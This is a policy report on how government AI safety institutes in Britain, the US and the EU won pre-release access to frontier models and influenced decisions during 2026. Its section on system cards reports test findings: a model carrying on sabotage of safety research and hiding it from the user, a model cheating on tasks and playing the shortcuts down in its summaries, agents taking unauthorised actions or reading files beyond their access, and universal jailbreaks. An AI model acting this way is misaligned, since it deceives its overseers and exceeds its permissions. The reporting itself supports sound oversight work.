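AI companies take on work and risk before they see any benefit from testing. Their engineers have to set up special access, explain how the safeguards work and fix what the testers find, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. The testers also learn things that would help an attacker or a competitor. AISI reduces the risk of leaks by having its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

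In return, the company gets free testing. At the earlier estimate of $350,000 a year per employee, ten American testers cost about $340,000 for five weeks. That saving is negligible for a company with yearly expenses of $12 billion. The testing is valuable mainly if government testers find faults that the company and its contractors have missed. A larger budget improves the institute's offer because it pays for more specialists and more attempts.

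Government testers can also draw on classified information that no private firm can sell, such as what hostile states can already do. Their access to it depends little on their budget, since even the small US centre can get much of it from other federal agencies.

A government test also makes a company's safety claims more believable. AISI has no commercial interest in the result, and outsiders know it has the staff to run the test. But the US centre also has a strong technical reputation, with about an eighth of AISI's budget.

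The last benefit is a better chance of avoiding stricter rules. In August 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government could legislate if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety Tests*. The American government was blunter. Its commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to release GPT-5.6 without government approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. Altman agreed to a delay but told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

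More funding does little to strengthen this part of the bargain. A bigger budget might even weaken the British threat of legislation, since ministers have less reason to legislate if voluntary testing works well.

### What each side loses if talks fail

A company that falls out with one institute can turn to other testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) names three such testers: the security firm Irregular, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Another four private organisations attacked the model's safeguards. Together these organisations can do much of the technical work, though none can offer a government's goodwill.

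An institute has few alternatives if a company refuses to share a model before release, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. It can still buy ordinary access after release, and it can test open-weight models without permission. A larger budget pays for more of both, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model that the company doesn't want to share.

A large institute also has more to lose if a company refuses it access, because it has permanent staff to keep busy and ministers have told voters that its early access makes the country safer. A company could use this to press for narrower tests or later access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He expects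 Washington to increasingly treat its lead in AI as a security asset.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that AISI take on more work that does not depend on early access. It could develop its Inspect software into the industry's standard testing tool, or help the government decide what private testing firms must be able to do. This would strengthen AISI's position with the companies, because less of its work would stop if they refused access. But it would also take up the time of technical staff, and the paper warns against overstretching them.

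### Agreements since 2023

Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised the British institute access to their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. In 2024 a parliamentary committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the MPs asked the next government to name any company that had refused. Although the British institute was already by far the best funded in the world, its budget had not been enough to make every company keep its promise.

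The US centre got access to AI companies similar to AISI's despite its small budget. In August 2024, when it had $10 million for the year, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. By September 2025, its work with OpenAI covered cyber, chemical and biological risks and attacks on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). AISI had started attacking OpenAI's safeguards that May, in a continuing programme not tied to a single launch.

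In 2026 the centre also had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. *The government gets early access to AI* describes tests in classified settings on versions of the models with weaker safeguards, which show what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website about these agreements. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing leading models. But outsiders can no longer easily check what the companies promised, which makes it less embarrassing for a company to do less than it promised.

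The American government then used a power that no safety institute has. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days after their release. A peer quoted in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to cut off foreign users. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* promised the US government closer cooperation on pre-release testing and more information sharing, although the centre's appropriation had not changed. Anthropic may have wanted closer cooperation anyway, but the export controls gave it a strong reason to offer more.

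### The interruption of September 2026

AISI's access to Anthropic's models became less secure that autumn, although its budget was still far larger than that of its American counterpart. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. TNW relayed a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations got access and that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from AISI before launch.

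The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models before UK access*. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The companies had to either disappoint AISI or displease the White House.

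Yet at about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, a British government spokesperson said in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had the same budget and staff in both cases, so they cannot explain why it got one model and not the other. Anthropic had more reason to be cautious because Washington had cut off its models in June. OpenAI may also have waited for an American review before giving AISI its model.

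Security is another possible reason. In July, AISI's tests let agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models act against real online projects. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But eWeek notes that Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5, which it otherwise restricted to selected American organisations. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it treated Mythos 5.1 differently.

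AISI regained its access in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from press reports of the White House's request to press reports of its reversal. AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days after the model's release. Narayan had lobbied for the change and also credited a meeting between King Charles, ministers and technology executives, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The government announced AISI's extra £120 million later that month, after access had returned, so diplomacy explains the reversal better than money does. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

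### How much testers see, and when

Early access is of little use if testers see only what an ordinary customer sees. When testing GPT-5.6, AISI could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger and the exact wording of the policy it applies. AISI could also see in real time whether OpenAI's classifiers labelled each request safe or dangerous. Real attackers can't see any of this, so they have to guess why an attack failed.

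OpenAI gave the four private organisations much the same view of its safeguards as it gave AISI. AISI's budget is therefore unlikely to be the main reason it gets such deep access. To grant such access, a company needs to trust the testers with its secrets and believe they will find something useful.

The date of access matters because companies keep changing a model until release, and sometimes afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the version of Mythos Preview AISI first tested was substantially less capable than a later one, so testing an early version can understate the danger. If testing happens too late, there is no time to check the company's fixes. After AISI broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards, a configuration problem prevented it from verifying OpenAI's fix, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack,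 UK AISI Reports*.

The private organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June, just over five weeks before OpenAI published the system card. OpenAI says AISI attacked the safeguards in several rounds but doesn't give dates for them.

President Trump's June executive order could shorten the time AISI has to test models. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order provides for a voluntary preview in which the US government sees certain models before any other partner. Suppose a company leaves four weeks for outside tests and the American review takes three of them. A test that needs 20 weeks of one person's work would then require 20 people for one week instead of five people for four. AISI can probably find 20 people, but a centre with 30 staff would have to stop most of its other work. Even a large budget makes up for only some of the lost time, because extra testers cannot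 make the company repair a fault faster, and AISI has to wait for the repair before it can test again.

### System cards model by model

Companies write their own system cards and decide which outside findings to include. The table draws on the cards and other public accounts of the tests.

| Model, 2026 | AISI access before release | Reported finding | Company's response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
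| GPT-5.5, April | Yes | AISI broke the cyber safeguards in six hours | OpenAI issued a fix, which AISI could not verify | Yellow |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Yes | AISI found ways round the safeguards | Anthropic released the models | Hansard |
| GPT-5.6, July | Yes | AISI broke the cyber safeguards in every round | OpenAI worked to fix the reported attacks | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Yes | OpenAI found it harder to attack than GPT-5.6 | OpenAI had strengthened training and safeguards | ITPro, OpenAI |
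| Mythos 5.1, September | No | An outside partner saw it read files it should not have reached | Anthropic rated the incident low severity | TNW, Anthropic |

The card for GPT-5.6 gives the most detail. AISI tested Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, on cyberattacks, sabotage of safety research, how easily people can monitor it, and the strength of its safeguards. In a simulated company network, Sol completed a 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended business networks once it was inside them. It added that real networks are larger and more complex than the simulation.

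In the sabotage tests, AISI found no confirmed case in which Sol started sabotaging safety research on its own. When AISI placed the model partway through an act of sabotage, it actively continued in about 1 per cent of runs, and in about three-quarters of those it hid this from the user. Sol sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in the tests less reassuring.

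AISI also gave Sol programming tasks with impossibly high targets to see whether it would cheat. The model often described its shortcuts as cheating in its private reasoning but played them down or left them out of its summary for the user. A monitor with access to the reasoning worked much better than one with access only to the model's actions. This result is useful to companies deciding how to supervise their agents, but it is harder to act on than a broken safeguard because the company may have to retrain the model.

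AISI tested the safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's defences for many different forbidden requests. It found them in every round, often within hours, and they did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported attacks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI had therefore changed what OpenAI did without making the safeguards secure.

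OpenAI might have found some of the same faults alone. It spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated searches for jailbreaks, and its fixes cut the success rate of the best attack it found from 10 per cent to zero. At a hypothetical $1.50 an hour, that search would cost over $1 million, more than the US centre's estimated computing budget for a year. AISI's testers still found other ways through, which is good evidence that they added something to OpenAI's own work, though OpenAI might eventually have found those weaknesses too.

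Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Anthropic reported that Fable performed about as well as Mythos when those safeguards were not triggered. Anyone who gets past them therefore has a model of roughly Mythos's ability.

A peer told the House of Lords that AISI had found ways round the model's safeguards before launch, some of which could yield instructions for dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models but did not say what Anthropic had fixed. Anthropic may have fixed some faults, or judged the rest less serious than the peer did. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified the general problem that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when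 a company and a public body disagree about a risk.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training methods and both internal and external testing. AISI's repeated successes against the older model gave OpenAI a reason to improve, but attacks by OpenAI's own staff and private testers did too. A partner that Anthropic did not name in its summary brought the file access in Mythos 5.1 to light. Anthropic therefore had outside help with the model even though AISI could not test it.

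### Whether money explains the missing American findings

Transformer pointed out in July that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several faults found by AISI and none found by the US centre. AISI has far more money and staff, but the card for GPT-5.5, released only three months before GPT-5.6, makes it doubtful that AISI's budget explains the difference.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card has separate entries for cyber evaluations by the US centre and by AISI. By July the US centre's entry was gone, although the centre's appropriation was still $10 million and AISI's budget had fallen by 13 per cent in April. If money were the main reason for an institute's visibility, the US centre should have been at least as visible in July as in April.

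Political control is a better explanation for the timing. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, and in July OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card. The ban may not have covered companies' own documents, but an official who could not publish a result would be unlikely to encourage a company to publish it. The centre had also lost its new director in April, which might have disrupted its work.

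Some findings may be classified. For example, a report on how a model could attack American infrastructure might be useful to the company but too dangerous to publish. The companies also had reasons to keep findings private. OpenAI was waiting for government approval to release GPT-5.6, and public criticism from a government tester could have made that approval harder to get.

Some American work may also appear under AISI's name. The two bodies have an agreement to share research and testing, and NIST lists a joint project among its recent updates. The number of faults reported in system cards is therefore a poor measure of what each body found.

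Money probably explains the breadth of AISI's testing. It tested GPT-5.6 in four areas, and a centre with about 30 people would struggle to do that for every major release. TNW reports that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also says AISI has more overall capacity. But a lack of capacity would be more likely to result in a short American entry than in none at all. If the administration lifted the publication ban and American findings returned to the cards without a budget increase, that would be strong evidence that money was not the main obstacle.

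### Whether AISI softens its findings

An institute that needs a company's permission to run future tests has a reason to soften its findings from earlier ones. It might describe a serious fault vaguely, agree to publish late or leave out a topic. A larger public budget keeps AISI from needing the company's money, but AISI still needs access to the company's models. Non-disclosure agreements make softening harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare what AISI told the company with what it published.

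AISI often publishes findings that are unflattering to AI companies. In August it reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Both companies had an interest in a milder account. The GPT-5.6 card also includes AISI's warning that more jailbreaks were likely, whereas OpenAI says it dealt with all the private testers' findings before launch. AISI could have left its warning out if it mainly wanted to please OpenAI.

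Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 within weeks of AISI's August report. There is no evidence that this was a punishment, and the White House's request is a more likely reason. Still, the timing could make AISI's managers more careful next time, even if Anthropic never intended that effect.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, defended its close relationships with AI companies before a parliamentary committee in September, saying they allow AISI to test models that represent major advances across the industry, according to Mint. In the Lords, the minister added that AISI publishes its findings so that others can act on them. These are fair answers to the charge that AISI is useless without legal powers, but they do not settle whether it leaves anything out of the findings it publishes. AISI could give stronger evidence by publishing, some months after each model's release, a list of the faults it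 reported and whether the company fixed them. It could withhold details that would help attackers. A company might refuse access on those terms, and AISI's budget would not enable it to insist.

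## Influence on their own governments: money compared with legal authority

A safety institute without powers of its own can still have a large effect if ministers act on its findings, because a government can order companies to do what the institute can only request. The US, Britain and the EU combined money and legal authority differently in 2026. The US centre is small, but its parent department used sweeping powers over AI models in June. Britain's AISI has far more money but no such powers behind it. The EU's AI Office can fine companies but has only a few dozen evaluators.

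### The American decisions of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing of new models. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing, as the Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company said the government did not object. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a way round the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the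 model, gave it 90 minutes, and then sent a letter imposing export controls. Users lost access to Fable by about ten that night.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* traces the order to a 2018 export control law and a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Treating access to a model as an export was a new use of those powers.

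Transformer reports that the US centre seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, and that its head at the time, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what the model could do. But the tests apparently had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and several business leaders. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Bessent was the first official to hear of Amazon's concerns, and that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, acted at Trump's direction.

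Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds a reason to doubt that the centre's work prompted the order. In the weeks before the launch, testers from the US government, AISI and private organisations helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none found a universal jailbreak. The US government let the launch go ahead on the basis of these results, including those from its own testers, and changed its mind after Amazon called with a warning.

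Experts disputed how serious the warning was. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had dismissed the problem when it should have fixed it or paused access.

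The centre had more say over the models' return. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem, but the centre and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged the changes inadequate, and Anthropic had to make more. Agency heads then approved the models one by one, and both were back on 1 July. This account comes from a single US official, who had an interest in making the process look technical. If it is right, the centre's opinion mattered more in late June than it had two weeks earlier, on the same budget, because Anthropic now needed the department's permission.

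Lutnick lifted the controls subject to conditions. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic promised closer cooperation and agreed to report malicious use of its models, and the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

Two White House offices, those for cybersecurity and for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Transformer describes the centre as only peripherally involved in these decisions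 too. OpenAI could legally have refused, but the government had just shut down a competitor's best models.

The administration has since built a more regular process, though not around the centre. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the June order gave the design of the testing framework to a group led by the NSA. The White House decided to keep the result secret. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. CNA reports that the centre does have a role in it. A plan to move three of the centre's officials would address the weakness exposed in June. A White House official said the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made.

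### What AISI has changed in Britain

AISI is much closer to the top of its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director, as Transformer reports. It also has formal partners. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's February 2025 announcement of AISI's new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said AISI would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse and with the defence ministry's science laboratory on the risks of advanced models, and would draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

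In February 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs and peers that AISI often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which enforces the law on online safety. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan described this as a division of labour in which AISI studies models before release and regulators enforce the law afterwards.

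AISI's clearest effects on government are in advice and guidance. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators on what to do about the risks that Mythos in particular might pose. AISI and the NCSC had also published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for advanced AI, according to Hansard. The minister added that many of the necessary precautions were basic. The NCSC would presumably have recommended those anyway, so AISI's tests may have changed the urgency of the advice more than its content.

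Other decisions are harder to credit to AISI. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that in October the government asked AISI and the NCSC to work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and said it might strengthen a cybersecurity bill. Two months earlier, AISI had published its own evidence of agents taking unauthorised actions. But OpenAI's agents had also got into an Australian government website, and Narayan cited this as an example in the speech announcing the plans, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Ministers would probably have wanted a response plan even without AISI's tests.

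Narayan, the minister, told the joint committee that the government had sought new powers over AI chatbots after conversations across Parliament and meetings with bereaved families. AISI may have helped in the background, but Narayan did not give it as a reason. There is no clear public example of a British law or a delayed launch that resulted from an AISI finding. Advice given privately to a prime minister leaves few traces, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence against AISI's influence than it would be for a body that worked in the open.

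The release of Fable 5 showed the limits of AISI's position, because the British government had no specific power to delay it when Anthropic went ahead despite the weaknesses AISI had found. Britons lost access to the model three days later because Amazon had telephoned the US government.

### The argument over a statutory footing

A law could protect AISI's existence and could also give it, or another body, the power to demand access to models and block their release. Most of the debate over a "statutory footing" is about that power.

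Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Kyle, then technology secretary, spoke of replacing the voluntary codes with a law that would make companies release their safety data. A year later there was still no bill. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further* (2025), the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney called for AISI to be given a statutory footing and regulatory powers.

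The government's replies have hardly changed. In response to a July 2025 written question on whether AISI would get statutory powers, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators should control most AI systems at the point of use. It gave much the same reply in October 2025 to a question about binding regulatory functions. In June 2026, four days after the American order, a peer asked for a power to delay or prevent dangerous launches, and the minister again said that sector regulators knew the risks best.

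A health regulator is well placed to oversee a diagnostic tool in a hospital because it understands the patients and the alternatives. But the argument for relying on sector regulators is weak for models that do damage before anyone has bought them. OpenAI's models, for example, attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and no British sector regulator is responsible for supervising such tests.

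By October 2026 ministers sounded readier to act, and Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

The most detailed proposal came in November from the House of Commons business and science committee. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator would be able to require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause risky training or testing, and delay or ban a model. Ministers would decide what risks are acceptable,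 and AISI would supply the evidence.

Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would help it get candid answers, because engineers will speak more freely to a scientist than to someone who can ban their product. Companies would still become somewhat more cautious with AISI, since they would know that its evidence goes to the regulator. The regulator would also have to compete with AISI for people who can judge that evidence.

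A British law would also have limited reach. It could keep a model off the British market and make access for testers a condition of sale. It could not easily stop training in California, and a company might respond by launching late in Britain or not at all. Even so, a condition of sale would give AISI legal recourse against a company that refuses to hand over its model, which no budget increase can provide.

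### The EU AI Office: powers first, staff later

The EU's AI Office already has most of the powers that the Commons committee wants. The EU's rules for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission, which includes the office, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. All providers must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

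The office can enforce these duties in steps. It can demand documents, require access to a model and test it, and order the company to correct a fault. It can also keep a model off the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, about 13 times the office's initial budget.

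The unit that would test the models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is slightly more than the US centre has and far fewer than AISI has. At the British cost per head used in the staffing estimates, 36 people would cost about £7 million (nearly $10 million) a year, before computing and other overheads. The office can also call on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times).

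The office used its new powers within a month, starting with the mildest, by sending two sets of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set asked about security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

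These requests were the only known use of the powers by early December. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test a model itself. A company that sends incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, so the office's requests have more force than any AISI can send.

Critics wanted enforcement to start sooner. The Hugging Face attack became public days before the office could enforce the rules. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The episode suggests that legal powers alone do not make a government well informed. AISI, which had no legal powers, was by then testing the same company's models before release.

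Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI said the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, and urged the Commission to use its powers early. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that a Commission official preferred to speak of "constructive dialogue" with companies. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences.

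The short time since August and the practice of starting with document requests explain the cautious start better than the small staff does, and the fear of American retaliation may have added to the delay. If a serious test takes ten people five weeks, three such teams could complete about 27 tests in a working year, or a dozen if legal work and follow-up took more than half their time. Either number would be enough to examine at least one major model from each leading developer. The staff are too few to match AISI's breadth, but they could have started a test by now.

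### Money and authority compared

| Body | Budget | Legal power | Closeness to decision-makers | Observed effect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | $10m, or about $15m with its loan | None of its own; its department can impose export controls | Inside the department, but on the edge of the June decisions | Little say in the withdrawal; reportedly forced further fixes, together with the NSA |
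| UK, AISI | £60m, before the extra £120m | None | A senior official advises the prime minister; close ties to the NCSC | Guidance and advice; no known delay to a launch |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m initially, for the whole office; 36 staff in the testing unit | Can demand documents and access, order corrections, block sales and impose fines | Part of the Commission, which takes the decisions | Information requests, including to more than 30 companies about training data |

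The three cases show that a government can act drastically without a well-funded institute, and that a company can start selling a model with faults that a well-funded institute has reported, even when the institute has an ally in the prime minister's office. They cannot show how much influence additional funding buys, because the countries differ in too many other ways, above all in where the companies are, and none of the three bodies has both a large budget and strong powers.

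Most of the support for the view that authority matters more than money comes from the American case. Transformer argues that even a budget as large as AISI's might not give the centre the authority it needs, because nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. With $100 million, the centre might have found Amazon's technique first, or told the White House within hours how serious it was. But Amazon would still have had Bessent's attention, and officials would have been free to ignore the centre.

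People who put expertise first reply that legal powers go unused without experts. The events of June suggest that governments may instead use them badly, which is worse. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary because there was no formal testing process or agreed threshold for a dangerous model. Officials could switch off Fable 5 without much technical help, but they needed the centre and the NSA to decide when it was safe to switch it on again.

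On balance, the institutes in Washington and London seem to lack legal authority more than money. Even authority short of a power to ban models would help. A rule that the government must obtain the US centre's assessment before restricting a model, and explain any departure from it, would cost almost nothing and would have changed the events of 12 June more than another $10 million in funding. Congress is considering larger changes. One section of the draft Great American AI Act would move the centre out of NIST and have it license the private organisations that audit AI companies. H.R. 9363 proposes only a study of such a move and of further powers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

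In Brussels the order is reversed, because the office already has legal authority. Money will start to matter once the office moves from questionnaires to tests. A company facing a fine of several hundred million euros will challenge every weakness in the evidence, and if the office took action against four or five developers at once, its 36 people would have to defend their results against far larger teams.

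## Influence between countries and the role of smaller institutes

Most countries with a safety institute have neither the United States' leverage over AI companies nor the EU's power to fine them, and their institutes are much smaller than Britain's. Their influence depends largely on what they can get from bigger institutes and what they can offer in return.

### Why countries spend too little on shared tests

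Institutes share test methods, software, findings and staff time. Software is the easiest to share, since anyone can download AISI's Inspect or Moonshot, the toolkit that Singapore's institute uses. Findings are harder to share because confidentiality agreements cover much of what testers learn about unreleased models. Institutes share staff time mostly through joint projects, though Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to explore staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

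A published test is close to what economists call a public good, because any country can use it, whoever paid for it, without leaving less for the others. Paul Samuelson set out the theory of public goods in 1954. Each country weighs the cost against only its own benefit, so together they spend too little on tests.

Suppose one large country and five small ones could all use the same set of tests. Every improvement is worth five times as much to the large country as to each small one, and each additional million spent improves the tests less than the last.

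| Spending on the tests | Worth to the large country | Worth to each small country | Worth to all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| First million | 3.0 million | 0.6 million | 6.0 million |
| Second million | 1.5 million | 0.3 million | 3.0 million |
| Third million | 0.8 million | 0.16 million | 1.6 million |
| Fourth million | 0.6 million | 0.12 million | 1.2 million |
| Fifth million | 0.4 million | 0.08 million | 0.8 million |

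The large country pays the first two million and then stops, because the third would be worth only 0.8 million to it. No small country pays anything, because even the first million is worth only 0.6 million to it. But the third and fourth million would each be worth more than a million to the six countries combined. If the large country paid one million of those two and each small country paid 0.2 million, all six would gain. A small country would gain even more if it paid nothing and the others covered its share. In 1966, Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described this pattern in NATO, where the largest members paid a disproportionate share of the common defence.

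The theory only partly fits AI tests. A published test becomes less reliable, because a model trained on its questions may score higher than it deserves. *Best Practice* (2026), which the institutes wrote together as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests keeping questions or answers private for this reason. Whoever builds a test also gains experienced staff and a say over what counts as a failure, so a small country has more reason to contribute than the example implies. CSIS expected the institutes to save money by not repeating each other's research, but noted that cooperation takes staff time. The same number of hours is a larger share of the staff time at an institute of 30 people than at one of 200.

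### The Network and its joint tests

The United States was the first chair of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has had the same ten members since their first meeting in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI. The new name also omits "safety", as the US centre's had since June, and this probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

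The members have published three joint tests, designed more to improve methods than to rate models. In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the Singaporean team first measured 89.9 per cent correct answers and the American team 96.4. The teams compared their code and traced the gap to how their software extracted answers and limited answer length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. On a reading test, the American team measured a score of 82.7 and the British team 73.3, after the Americans had put more work into the instructions. Gaps of that size matter because a company with results from two governments could quote the more favourable one.

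*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, in February 2025, in which Singapore's institute evaluated two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The test used over 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get past safeguards). Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest in every language. Britain led a separate part of the test on cybersecurity.

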